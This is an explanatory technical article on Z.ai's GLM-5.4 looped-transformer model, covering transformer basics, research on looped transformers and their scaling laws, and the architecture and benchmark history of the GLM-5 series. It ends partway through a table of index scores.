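# GLM-5.4: Z.ai's 750-billion-parameter looped model with image input and a million-token context

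## What Z.ai released, and the terms needed to follow it

GLM-5.4 is a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. The Chinese company Z.ai released it on 23 November 2026. It is Z.ai's first flagship model to run part of its own network twice. Every piece of text goes through a block of 28 layers, or processing stages, in the middle of the model two times before it moves on. Z.ai calls the design a Loop Transformer. Its announcement, excerpted in *GLM-5.4* (Willison, 2026), describes the result as "a deeper network without increasing the parameter count". GLM-5.4 has about 750 billion parameters, which are the learned numbers inside a network, and Z.ai claims "intelligence levels comparable to 2T-3T parameter models", meaning models with two to three trillion. *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026) points out that the company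 published no benchmark scores for the model itself to support this claim.

The model accepts images as well as text and can take in about a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). Z.ai had already offered the million-token capacity in GLM-5.2 in June, and its release notes, *New Released*, show that a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, accepted images in August. On release day, Z.ai opened GLM-5.4 to every subscriber of its Coding Plan, which gives programmers a quota of model use inside coding tools. It held back the public programming interface until it had finished a safety assessment, according to 罗's Beijing News report, *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域* (2026).

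### The company

Tang Jie and Li Juanzi, computer scientists at Tsinghua University in Beijing, founded Z.ai in 2019. The company was known abroad as Zhipu AI until 2025 and is still called Zhipu in China. It has kept its ties to Tsinghua, and the technical report *GLM-4.5* (2025) carries both names. Its shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. By late June they had gained 2,000%, according to The Business Times' *Zhipu said to weigh multibillion-dollar share sale in Hong Kong* (2026), and the company's market value had passed HK$1 trillion (roughly US$128 billion), according to Feng's *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* (2026). By August its market value had fallen to about US$62 billion.

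On 16 January 2025, a year before the flotation, the US government added the company to its Entity List, a register of foreign organizations subject to export restrictions. The rule in the Federal Register (2025) lists Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology, the company's legal name at the time, and several affiliates. Suppliers need a license to provide them with anything that US export rules cover, and officials review applications with a presumption of denial. The restriction applies only to supplying the company, so Americans can still buy from it and use its models.

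Many of them can do so without dealing with Z.ai, because the company usually publishes its models' weights (another word for parameters) for anyone to download and run. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, notes that GLM-5 came out under the permissive MIT license, and Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* describes that model as open-weights too. For GLM-5.4, the company has so far only promised to release the weights "after completing necessary safety hardening".

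### One token's path through a transformer

GLM-5.4 is a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer works on tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The sentence "The kettle whistled because it was hot" might become seven tokens, one per word, while a rare word could take three or four.

For each token in its vocabulary, the model stores a list of learned numbers. When the token appears in a text, the model copies that list to create the token's hidden state, which is the list of numbers that represents the token as it moves through the network. A hidden state might be (0.3, −1.2, 0.8, 0.1) in a toy model, but it has thousands of entries in a large one. The hidden state of "it" starts out the same in every sentence, so the layers have to add the information that this particular "it" refers to a kettle.

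A layer does this in two steps. The first is attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The model multiplies each hidden state by three learned tables of numbers and gets three shorter lists, the query, the key and the value. To process "it", the model compares the query of "it" with the key of each earlier token by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Say the query of "it" is (1, 2), the key of "kettle" is (0, 1) and the key of "whistled" is (0.2, 0.2). Then "kettle" scores 2.0 and "whistled" scores 0.6. Leaving the other tokens aside, and a scaling factor that real models apply, the model turns these scores into weights that sum to one by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total:

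- kettle: 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.82) = 0.80
- whistled: 1.82 / (7.39 + 1.82) = 0.20

The last part is a weighted average of the values. If "kettle" has the value (1, 0) and "whistled" has (0, 2), the result is (0.8, 0.4), which combines most of the value of "kettle" with a little of the value of "whistled". The model multiplies this result by another learned table and adds the product to the hidden state of "it". A large model does many such comparisons in parallel. GLM-5.3 makes 64 in each layer, according to documentation from the cloud provider Vultr.

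The second step is a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a large learned table, suppresses some of the resulting numbers, multiplies by another table and adds the result to the original hidden state. Much of a model's factual knowledge seems to be stored in these tables.

Because both steps add to the hidden state, each layer outputs a list of the same length as the one it received, which makes a loop possible. In GLM-5.4, according to Maier's account of Z.ai's diagram, a token passes once through layers 1 to 26, twice through layers 27 to 54, and once through the last 24. The output of layer 54 is the right length to go back into layer 27, but its content may not be suitable, since layer 27 was trained on the output of layer 26. Z.ai therefore had to add a control on how much each pass may change the hidden state.

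After the last layer, the model compares the final hidden state with every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities, much as in attention. After "The kettle whistled because it was", the token "hot" might get 40% and "boiling" 30%. The model picks one token, appends it to the text, and processes it from the first layer onward. A 500-token answer takes about 500 passes through the layers.

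### Total and active parameters

The parameters are all the numbers in those tables. A table that turns a list of four numbers into a list of three has 4 × 3 = 12 parameters. Training sets their values, which then stay fixed whatever the user types. At one byte each, 750 billion parameters take up 750 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary graphics card holds.

A model of this size would be very slow if it used every parameter for each token. Z.ai avoids this, as most developers of large models do, with a mixture of experts. Most layers replace one big feed-forward network with many small ones, called experts, and a small router that scores the experts for each token and sends the token to those with the highest scores. Vultr lists 256 experts for GLM-5.3, of which each token uses 8. In a given layer, "kettle" might go to experts 12, 40 and six others, and "because" to a different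 eight. Each token therefore uses about 3% of the expert parameters in the layer.

This means a model's size is given as two numbers, the total parameters it stores and the active parameters it uses for any one token. GLM-5, from which Z.ai built GLM-5.4, has 744 billion total and 40 billion active parameters by SemiAnalysis's figures, so about 5% are active. The share is higher than 3% because every token uses some parts of the network, such as attention. The older GLM-4.5 was smaller but used a larger share of its parameters for each token, 32 billion of 355 billion, or about 9%.

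### The key-value cache and the context window

When the model writes its 501st token, attention uses the keys and values of the previous 500. These don't change once computed, so the model keeps them in memory, in the key-value cache. This avoids recomputing them, but the cache grows with every token and every layer. GLM-5.4's three groups of layers add up to 78 layers. If each layer stored 1,000 numbers per token, the model would store 78,000 numbers per token. One user's conversation of a million tokens would then take 78 billion numbers, or 78 gigabytes at one byte each.

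A loop could increase this memory use. The hidden states are different on the second pass, so the keys and values are too, and a simple implementation would store both sets. In the example, that means storing keys and values for another 28 layers, which would take another 28 gigabytes. Z.ai avoids most of this increase by having the second pass reuse entries from the first.

The context window is the largest amount of text and images, counted in tokens, that a model can take in at once. Instructions, files, earlier replies and the model's own reasoning all have to fit in it. GLM-5.1 had a window of 200,000 tokens. SemiAnalysis reports that GLM-5.2 raised it to 1,048,576, and GLM-5.4 has kept it at about a million. English text averages roughly three quarters of a word per token, so the older window held about 150,000 words, the length of a long novel, and the newer one holds over 750,000.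 A software project of 60,000 lines, at ten tokens a line, comes to 600,000 tokens, which fits in the newer window but is three times what the older one could hold.

### Stored knowledge and computation per token

A model's capacity to store knowledge depends mainly on its number of parameters. The amount of computation it can do on each token depends on the number and size of the layers the token passes through. In an ordinary transformer, parameters and computation usually increase together, because each added layer has its own parameters. A looped transformer can do more computation without adding parameters by running the same layers more than once.

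Each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so 40 billion active parameters mean roughly 80 billion operations, not counting the comparisons between tokens in attention. GLM-5.4 has 78 layers but runs 28 of them twice, which makes 106 layer runs per token. If the layers are about equal in size and the active parameters are still those of GLM-5, looping raises computation by 36%, to around 109 billion operations per token. Looping doesn't change the total or active parameter counts, because it reuses the same parameters. The active count is normally a fair guide to how much computation a model needs, but it understates the computation in a looped model.

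Extra computation helps with only some questions. A second pass through the layers can't supply the melting point of gallium if it isn't in the parameters or the prompt. But it can help a model find d in a program with the lines a = 7, b = a, c = b, d = c. In a simplified picture, attention in one layer can carry the value one link along the chain, so finding d takes three layers. A two-layer model would fall short, but running the same two layers twice would give four steps, one more than needed. A model can also get more computation by writing out its reasoning, since each token takes another pass through the network, but the user has to wait for those tokens. Maier reports that Z.ai justifies the loop by arguing that large software projects, mechanical design and long chains of reasoning are limited more by computation than by stored facts.

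This is plausible, but it does not fully explain Z.ai's headline claim. Even if the second pass were worth as much as 28 new layers, GLM-5.4 would only match an ordinary model with 106 layers of the same size. That model would have about one trillion parameters, well below the two to three trillion in Z.ai's comparison. Either the rest of the gain comes from another source, such as GLM-5.4's further training, or the repeated layers are worth more than new ones. This estimate is crude, because developers make models wider as well as deeper and quality does not rise in proportion to size. Repeating layers also does not add capacity to store facts, and a model with three trillion parameters has four times as much of it as GLM-5.4.

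TechNode reported that a member of Z.ai's operations team said the company had spent the previous three months scaling up both its models and the loop. Management expected to release GLM-5.5, a flagship model with about three trillion parameters, in December, according to *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* (吕, 2026).

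## Looped transformers from 2018 to November 2026

The idea of running the same layers repeatedly comes from *Universal Transformers* (2018), published a year before Z.ai was founded. In it, Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues replaced the usual stack of different layers with a single layer that the model applied repeatedly. Transformers, which were new at the time, translated well but failed at tasks as simple as copying a string if it was longer than the ones in training. Recurrent neural networks, the older design, handled such tasks more easily. They apply the same weights at each word, but they are slow to train because they read a text one word at a time. Dehghani and colleagues kept the repeated weights but had the model process all the tokens together on each pass through the layer.

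The number of passes could differ from token to token. After each pass the model computed a probability of stopping for every token, and a token that had stopped kept its hidden state while the others went on. Dehghani and colleagues tested this on bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of question about very short stories. Some answers depend on one sentence of the story and others on two or three. For instance, a model may have to work out where a football is from the facts that John picked it up and then went to the kitchen. With 10,000 training examples per task, an ordinary transformer got 15.2% of the questions wrong and failed 10 of the 20 tasks, meaning its error rate on each of those was above 5%. The Universal Transformer with early stopping got 0.21% wrong and failed none. It averaged 2.3 passes on questions that needed one fact, 3.1 on those that needed two and 3.8 on those that needed three.

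Early stopping has proved less successful than looping itself. It slightly lowered translation quality in 2018, and *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) reports that a Universal Transformer barely increased its number of passes on problems harder than those in training. When the task was to tell whether a path connects two points in a network, the model did no better than chance once the path had eight or more steps. GLM-5.4 avoids the problem by making two passes for every token.

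### Looped language models in 2025

Looped models reached several billion parameters in 2025. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained one called Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters and only eight layers. The first two layers read the text in, the middle four form the repeated block, and the last two turn the result into a prediction. GLM-5.4 has the same three-part layout on a far larger scale. In Huginn, each pass through the block takes two inputs, the hidden state s from the previous pass and the output e of the first two layers:

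s_i = R(e, s_{i−1})

Here R is the block and i counts the passes. Each pass receives e again, so the original text stays available however many passes there are. The number of passes varied randomly during training, around an average of 32, so that users could choose it later. At 32 passes, a token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

This saves memory but not computation. The repeated block has about 1.5 billion parameters and the other layers together have about the same number, so 32 passes require as much computation as an ordinary model of roughly 50 billion parameters. Geiping and colleagues found that scores on reasoning tests kept improving up to about that amount of computation. Scores on GSM8K, a test of math word problems, benefited from many passes, while scores on OpenBookQA, which asks elementary science questions, levelled off sooner.

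Later that year Zhu and colleagues presented Ouro in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. Ouro repeats its whole stack of layers, with no separate layers at the start or end, and uses a learned mechanism to decide how many times. Its two versions, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, matched or beat much larger ordinary models on reasoning tests, as Huginn had. But Wang, Zhang and colleagues at Tsinghua University and ByteDance point out in *SMELT* (2026) that neither project compared its model with an ordinary one that did the same amount of computation. Some or all of the gain could therefore have come from the extra computation, which an ordinary model can also do if it has more layers.

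Saunshi and colleagues had run a fairer test in early 2025, on models of 170 million to 1 billion parameters. They compared looped models with ordinary models of the same size and with ordinary models that did the same amount of computation. According to *SMELT*, the looped models predicted text less well than the ordinary ones with equal computation, but did disproportionately well on reasoning tasks. This would be expected if predicting ordinary text depends more on stored facts than reasoning does. Saunshi and colleagues also found that repeating only a middle group of layers gave better text prediction than repeating all of them. Most later designs, including GLM-5.4's, repeat only middle layers. This probably works better because the first and last layers are specialized for turning words into internal representations and back again, while the middle layers are more alike.

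### Why loops are hard to train

A loop can amplify its own errors. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, describe each pass with an equation in which h is the hidden state after a given number of passes and e is again the output of the early layers:

h_{t+1} = A·h_t + B·e + R(h_t, e)

A and B are learned tables of numbers, and R stands for everything the transformer layers do. The trouble comes from A. If A multiplied each number in the hidden state by 1.1, the numbers would grow 21-fold after 32 passes, even without the other terms. With a factor of 0.9, they would shrink to about 3% of their starting size, and the contributions of e and R would dominate. Earlier looped designs let A take any value or fixed its factor at exactly 1. Prairie and colleagues tracked A through training and found that the runs that failed were those in which its largest factor had reached 1 or more.

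Their model, Parcae, calculates A with a formula that can only give factors below 1. They tried it at five learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the parameters. Parcae trained successfully at all five, while the older design did so only at the lowest. A Parcae model with 770 million parameters and eight passes scored 25.07 on Core, a collection of language tests, against 25.45 for an ordinary transformer with 1.3 billion parameters.

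Two passes leave much less room for growth, since 1.1 × 1.1 is only 1.21, but training can still become unstable. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also used two passes in *LoopCoder*, and in early experiments their training signal grew out of control as it travelled back through the loop. They attributed this partly to training from scratch, because the shared layers then have to learn the basic structure of language and code while also learning to work in a loop.

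### Converting a trained model

Developers can train a looped transformer with the loop from the first step, as Geiping and colleagues did, or add a loop to a trained ordinary transformer and continue training. The second method reuses the original model's training. McLeish and colleagues used it in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025), where the repeated part is again a block in the middle of the model. Z.ai also used this method, starting from GLM-5.

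LoopCoder, from Beihang University and the company IQuest Research, applied conversion to a large programming model. Yang and colleagues started with a trained dense model, meaning one without a mixture of experts, and combined the weights of representative layers to initialize a repeated block. The looped model has 40 billion parameters in 80 layers, and every token goes through all 80 twice. Its pre-training covered more than 12 trillion tokens of code and general text, and the whole project took over a million GPU hours. The loop stayed in place during later training in instruction following and reasoning. Yang and colleagues consider it essential to introduce the loop during pre-training.

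In the second pass, each token makes two comparisons with other tokens, one using the keys and values from the first pass and one using those that earlier tokens have produced in the second. A learned weight between 0 and 1 mixes the two results. At a weight of 0.7, 70% of the outcome comes from the first comparison. The model can therefore use both the complete text as the first pass processed it and the refinements made since.

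Yang and colleagues compared the instruction-following version with DenseCoder, their own model of the same size without the loop (scores in percent):

| Test | DenseCoder | LoopCoder |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 72.4 | 76.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (tasks on a command line) | 25.0 | 33.0 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 62.4 | 68.9 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming contests) | 43.5 | 48.5 |

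LoopCoder won on all four, and by a useful margin. It is harder to tell how much of that was due to the loop. An ordinary model with 40 billion parameters uses at most 40 billion for each token, but the specifications list 80 billion for both models, which makes sense only for the looped one. If DenseCoder ran its layers once, LoopCoder did about twice as much computation per token. The results would then show that a model of a given size improves when it computes more, which is useful to anyone short of memory, but not that a loop is the best use of the extra computation.

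### What an extra pass is worth

To settle that, researchers turned to scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and training data. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. The standard law has three parts:

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. The formula does not account for looping, because each parameter counts once no matter how often the model uses it.

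Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, split N into the parameters a token meets once and those in the repeated block, and gave the second group extra weight:

L = E + A·(N_once + r^φ·N_rec)^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

Here r is the number of passes. If φ were 1, four passes through a block would be worth as much as four separate blocks, and if φ were 0, the last three passes would add nothing. Schwethelm and colleagues trained 116 models with one, two, four or eight passes. Every model ran 20 layers in total, counting repeats, so models with more passes had fewer distinct layers and the computation per token stayed almost the same. The best fit was φ = 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.41 to 0.53.

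Two passes are then equivalent to 2^0.46 = 1.38 blocks, so the second pass adds 38% of what a new block would add, for the same computation. Four passes are equivalent to 1.89 blocks. In one example, a looped model with 410 million parameters and four passes performed like an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as one with a billion. The looped models had higher loss than the ordinary ones at all six compute budgets, and the gap grew with the number of passes. The gap remained in a pair of models trained with about 20 times the largest budget.

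The exponent depends on how the loop is built and trained. It rose to 0.65 when Schwethelm and colleagues carried two parallel hidden states from pass to pass and let the model mix them. It fell to 0.38 when they sent the training signal back through only the last passes, a common shortcut that Huginn also used. They left converting trained models into looped ones for later work, so 0.46 may not hold for a model like GLM-5.4.

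Prairie and colleagues had instead fixed the size of the model and compared two uses of extra computation, more training data and more passes through the loop. For a model with 370 million parameters, data alone was better at the smallest amount of computation, with a Core score of 16.8 against 15.2 for the looped model. With four times as much computation, the looped model led by 20.1 to 18.1. By their fit, the best use of ten times the computation is about 2.5 times as many passes and six times as much data. So a looped model can lose to a larger model and still beat a model of its own size that trains for longer. The comparison at equal size is more useful to a company that has already settled on 750 billion parameters.

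### Looping a mixture of experts

Schwethelm and colleagues' looped models may have done worse than the ordinary ones because they had fewer parameters. The two kinds of model did the same amount of computation, but the looped models had only about 61% as many parameters with two passes. This is unavoidable in a dense model, but a mixture of experts can gain parameters without more computation per token. *SMELT* used this to match looped and ordinary models on computation per token, total parameters and the size of the key-value cache.

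One of its ordinary models had 12 layers, hidden states of 1,280 numbers and 192 experts per layer. The looped version ran the middle six layers twice, for a total of 18 layer runs. To offset the extra computation, Wang and colleagues cut the hidden states to 1,056 numbers. They raised the number of experts per layer to 288 to make up the lost parameters. These changes brought computation to within 3% and total parameters to within 1% of the ordinary model. The researchers built such pairs at four scales, up to 54 billion parameters.

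This time the looped design did better. At a training budget of 10^20 operations, it needed 6.8 to 10.0% less computation to reach the same loss, depending on the share of parameters in use. At 10^21 operations, the saving was 14.7 to 18.0%. The advantage was largest on code, and the looped models also beat their ordinary counterparts in 83 of 96 comparisons on a collection of 22 tests. This is the best evidence so far that looping has a benefit beyond the extra arithmetic, and it comes from the same broad type of model as GLM-5.4. The benefit is modest, though. With a saving of 18%, the ordinary design would need about 1.2 times as much computation to reach the same loss.

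The same study found that two passes worked better than three or four. To keep the computation equal, models with more passes had narrower hidden states, and beyond two passes the narrowing hurt performance more than the extra passes helped. A concurrent study by Gao and colleagues, on models with 6 and 20 billion parameters, also found two passes best. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) reports that a related design also stops improving after a small number of loops.

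Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, replaced the power r^φ with a curve that levels off. A power keeps growing, so a small model with enough passes would eventually match a model of any size. The three researchers, who work at Meta, fitted their formula to more than 1,000 measurements on models with up to 1 billion active parameters:

N_eff = N_act + k₁·N_loop·(1 − e^(−(R−1)/k₂))

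N_act is the number of active parameters, N_loop is the number of those in the repeated block, and R is the number of passes. N_eff is the number of active parameters in an equivalent model without looping. The constants k₁ and k₂ set the limit on the gain from extra passes and how quickly the curve approaches it. Both are larger when a model uses a smaller share of its parameters for each token. According to the fitted values, a second pass in a dense model adds 19% as much as a new block would, and any number of extra passes adds at most 37%. In a model that uses an eighth of its parameters for each token, a second pass adds 22%, and the limit rises to 73%.

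Chen and colleagues suggest that experts raise the ceiling because a token can go to different ones on each pass, but the effect they measured was fairly small. In models with eight times as many experts as each token uses, a token reached 1.21 times as many different experts in two passes as in one, and 1.70 times as many in eight. *SMELT* also found that the two passes mostly chose the same experts, and that the second tended to push the hidden state further in the same direction as the first.

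These laws disagree about the value of a second pass, and they come from small models that were looped from the start. As a rough guide, they imply that running GLM-5.4's 28 layers a second time would help as much as adding 6 to 11 new layers, but would take as much computation as adding 28.

Loss may understate how much looping helps reasoning, however. Chen and colleagues also trained two larger models with equal training computation, an ordinary one with 2.9 billion parameters and a looped one with 1.3 billion. With four passes, the looped model performed about as well on reasoning tests as the ordinary one, which was more than twice its size. It scored 41.5% against 42.9% on GSM8K, and 31.5% against 29.8% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. But it scored only 27.1% against 39.8% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, and needed about 1.5 times as much computation to produce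 each token. A claim that a looped model equals one several times larger may therefore be true for some tasks and badly wrong for others. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference on math word problems in their much smaller models, so even the advantage in reasoning is not certain at every scale.

### Inkling 2 Mini

The American company Thinking Machines Lab released a looped model, Inkling 2 Mini, on 20 November 2026, three days before GLM-5.4 came out. It has 26.4 billion parameters and runs its middle layers three times for every token. In the announcement, which Willison quotes, the company says that the loop lets the model "reach the right answer with fewer tokens", especially when it works as a programming agent. Thinking Machines Lab was founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, and had released its first model, Inkling, in July. At the time, it was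 concentrating on models that customers could adapt rather than trying to beat OpenAI or Anthropic on benchmarks, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

That would make the loop a partial substitute for written reasoning. A third pass makes every token slower to produce, but the answer may still arrive sooner if the model writes fewer tokens. Using three passes does not contradict the studies that favored two. *SMELT* offset the extra computation of a third pass by making the model narrower. If the size is fixed and the developer accepts the extra computation, a third pass still helps, according to the curve that Chen and colleagues fitted. For a model that uses an eighth of its parameters, the curve puts the benefit of the third pass at about two thirds that of the second.

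Thinking Machines published the weights of Inkling 2 Mini immediately, so anyone can examine the loop or change the number of passes. With GLM-5.4, outsiders can so far only send prompts and read the answers.

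## The GLM-5 series, February to September 2026

Z.ai released four full-size models in this series before GLM-5.4, all with nearly the same architecture. The company and Tsinghua University described that architecture in *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report on the first model. GLM-5 has fewer but wider layers than GLM-4.5. The report's text gives 80 layers, but its table lists 78 ordinary layers and one extra that predicts several tokens ahead to speed up generation. Of the 78, the first three each have a single feed-forward network and the other 75 are mixture-of-experts layers, so the block that GLM-5.4 repeats contains only mixture-of-experts layers.

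GLM-4.5 had 92 ordinary layers. Z.ai reduced the number because the experts are on different chips, which have to exchange data in every layer. GLM-5.4's loop cancels this benefit because it requires 106 layer runs per token, more than GLM-4.5 required.

Z.ai trained the base model on 28.5 trillion tokens. The first 27 trillion were general text and code. In the remaining stages, Z.ai lengthened the training texts to 32,000 tokens, then to 128,000 and finally to 200,000. This later material included about 10 million reported software problems, each paired with the change that fixed it and the relevant files.

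### The compressed key-value cache

GLM-5 uses multi-head latent attention, a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek that reduces how much the model stores for each token. Ordinary attention would store a separate key and value for each of the 64 parallel comparisons in a layer, and the values alone would take up 64 × 256 = 16,384 numbers per token. GLM-5 instead multiplies the hidden state by a learned table to get a much shorter list and stores only that. Other learned tables then compute the keys and values for each comparison from this list.

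The stored list has 576 numbers per token in each layer, or about 45,000 across the 78 layers. At one byte per number, a million tokens would take 45 gigabytes. Z.ai also tested a common alternative in which groups of comparisons share keys and values. That alternative stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, so a million tokens would take 160 gigabytes.

The compression hurt quality at first. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, the compressed version scored 33.5 against 38.5 for the alternative. Z.ai then changed the training method so that the tables for each comparison could change at different rates, and the version it chose for GLM-5 scored 36.6. The *GLM-5* report describes the two designs as equal after this change, which is true on the reading test RACE but not quite true on HumanEval.

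### How the indexer selects tokens

Compression saves memory, but the model would still have to compare each new token with every earlier one. GLM-5 avoids this with DeepSeek Sparse Attention. A small additional component, the indexer, gives every earlier token a rough score, and the main attention then looks only at the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's report on the first model series to use the method, defines the score as:

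I(t,s) = Σ_j w(t,j) · ReLU(q(t,j) · k(s))

Here t is the current token and s is an earlier one. The indexer makes several comparisons of its own, numbered j, each with a query q and a weight w that depend on the current token. They all use the same key k, which comes from the earlier token. ReLU replaces a negative result with zero, so a poor match in one comparison can't cancel out a good match in another.

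For example, an indexer might make two comparisons for the word "it" in "The kettle whistled because it was hot" and keep two tokens. The first comparison has the query (1, 2) and a weight of 0.7, and the second has the query (2, −1) and a weight of 0.3.

| Earlier token | Key | First comparison | Second comparison | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (−1, 0) | −1, becomes 0 | −2, becomes 0 | 0 |
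| kettle | (0, 1) | 2 | −1, becomes 0 | 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 |
| whistled | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3 |
| because | (0.5, −0.5) | −0.5, becomes 0 | 1.5 | 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 |

The indexer keeps "kettle" and "whistled". The main attention then compares "it" with only these two words, using its own queries and keys. GLM-5's indexer makes 32 comparisons with lists of 128 numbers. It keeps 2,048 tokens, which is about 1% of a 200,000-token text.

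Z.ai added the indexer after training the base model with full attention. For the first 1,000 steps, it froze the rest of the model and trained the indexer to imitate the full attention. The target for each earlier token was the share of attention it received, summed over all the parallel comparisons. Z.ai then switched on the selection and trained the whole model for another 20 billion tokens. DeepSeek had used 944 billion tokens for the same stage.

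The conversion worked well on the whole. In tests with texts of 128,000 tokens, the sparse version scored 86.0 against the original's 79.7 on SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages, it scored 63.0 against 66.3. The *GLM-5* report calls the method "lossless by construction", which is too strong, because a token that the indexer leaves out has no direct influence in that layer. Still, Z.ai had changed the architecture of a very large trained model with less than 0.1% of its original training data. It later used continued training to add the loop as well.

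The token selection caused problems in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. One program generates the attempts and another computes the updates, and both need to select the same tokens. The fast routines for finding the top 2,048 tokens did not always return the same result, and the model's performance collapsed after a few training steps when they were used. Z.ai switched to a slower routine with consistent results and kept the indexer's weights fixed during reinforcement learning.

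### Which chips Z.ai used

Several outlets reported that Z.ai had trained GLM-5 without American hardware. TechBriefly's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.1 model surpassing competitors in benchmarks* (2026), for example, describes it as "trained entirely on Huawei Ascend chips". If so, the export restrictions on the company would have done little to stop it from training a leading model.

The technical report does not support this, because it never names the training chips. Its section on Chinese hardware is about running the finished model, which Z.ai adapted to chips from Huawei and six other Chinese makers. For example, engineers stored the experts' parameters at four bits each to fit GLM-5 on a single Huawei server.

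According to the report, one of the routines that failed in reinforcement learning was written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so Z.ai probably ran at least some of that training on Nvidia chips. This is not conclusive, since some Chinese chips can run adapted CUDA code, but nothing in Z.ai's own account supports the claim that it used only Huawei chips.

### From GLM-5 to GLM-5.3

Z.ai first released GLM-5 anonymously, as "Pony Alpha" on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. By Z.ai's count, a quarter of the users who guessed its origin thought it was a new Claude model from Anthropic. In February, Z.ai revealed that Pony Alpha was GLM-5. The model scored 77.8% on SWE-bench Verified, against 73.8% for its predecessor, GLM-4.7, and 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5. But on SWE-rebench, which collects recent programming problems that are unlikely to have been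 in the training data, GLM-5 solved 42.1% and GLM-4.7 solved 41.3%, a difference within the margin of error.

GLM-5.1 followed on 7 April with the same architecture and more post-training, the stage in which developers teach a base model to follow instructions, reason and work as an agent. Z.ai designed it for long tasks. The company said earlier models made quick gains with familiar techniques and then got stuck, while GLM-5.1 could keep improving a solution over hundreds of rounds. TechBriefly reported that it could work on a single programming task for up to eight hours.

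GLM-5.2, released in June, introduced the million-token context window and the first architectural change in the series. In a text that long, the indexer takes more computation than any other part of the model. Scoring one earlier token takes 32 × 128 = 4,096 multiplications, so at the millionth token the indexer performs about 4.1 billion in every layer. Over 78 layers that comes to 320 billion, eight times the 40 billion multiplications that the active parameters require.

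However, neighboring layers mostly select the same tokens. *IndexCache* (2026), cited by Raschka in *GLM-5.2 IndexShare*, measured an overlap of 70 to 100%. Z.ai therefore ran the indexer in only one of every four layers and let the next three reuse its list, a method it calls IndexShare. Each layer still computes its own attention over the selected tokens.

This cuts the indexer's 320 billion multiplications to about 80 billion. The total, which also includes 40 billion for the active parameters and roughly 11 billion for the main attention, falls by a factor of 2.8, from about 370 billion to 130 billion. Z.ai's announcement, *GLM-5.2* (2026), gives a factor of 2.9. The gain in speed is smaller, as Raschka points out, because other work, such as moving the cache in memory, also takes time. In the *IndexCache* tests, a smaller model that kept a quarter of its indexers processed a 200,000-token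 text up to 1.82 times as fast and generated output up to 1.48 times as fast.

GLM-5.2 also let users choose between two effort levels, high and max, and GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August, added a low setting. According to the *GLM-5.3* model card, the model "uses the same base model as GLM-5.2", and all of its gains come from post-training. Those gains include a sharp rise in hacking ability, which led Z.ai to delay releasing the weights. Vultr's *Z.ai GLM 5.3* describes the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, also from August, as natively multimodal, which usually means a model learned from images and text together rather than having image input added later.

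Z.ai's own coding results rose with every version (scores in percent):

| Model | NL2Repo (building a whole program from a description) | SWE-bench Pro (changing real software) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 35.9 | 55.1 | – |
| GLM-5.1 | 42.7 | 58.4 | 63.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 48.9 | 62.1 | 81.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.0 | – | 88.2 |

The GLM-5 figures come from a summary of the next release, *GLM-5.1 Excels in Long-Horizon Agentic Coding*. Small differences between scores mean little because the testing conditions changed. Z.ai has published two Terminal-Bench scores for GLM-5.1, the 63.5 in its GLM-5.2 announcement and 62.0 in its code repository, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*.

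In the last step in the table, between June and August, post-training alone added nine points on NL2Repo and seven on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and raised the score on the harder Terminal-Bench 3.0 from 4.6% to 28.3%. If GLM-5.4 beats GLM-5.3, more post-training could account for much of the difference, so comparing the two can't show how much the loop contributed. The loop is still new to the series. IndexShare only removed repeated work from the indexer, and every token still went through each layer once.

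### Why the scores fell on a new index

The best-known outside scores for these models come from Artificial Analysis, a company that combines results from several tests into an Intelligence Index. It has changed the tests repeatedly in 2026, so scores from different versions of the index are not comparable.

| Model | Score | Index version |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 50 | 4.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 53 | 4.1 series |
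| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 4.1 series |
| GLM-5.3 | 32 | 5 |

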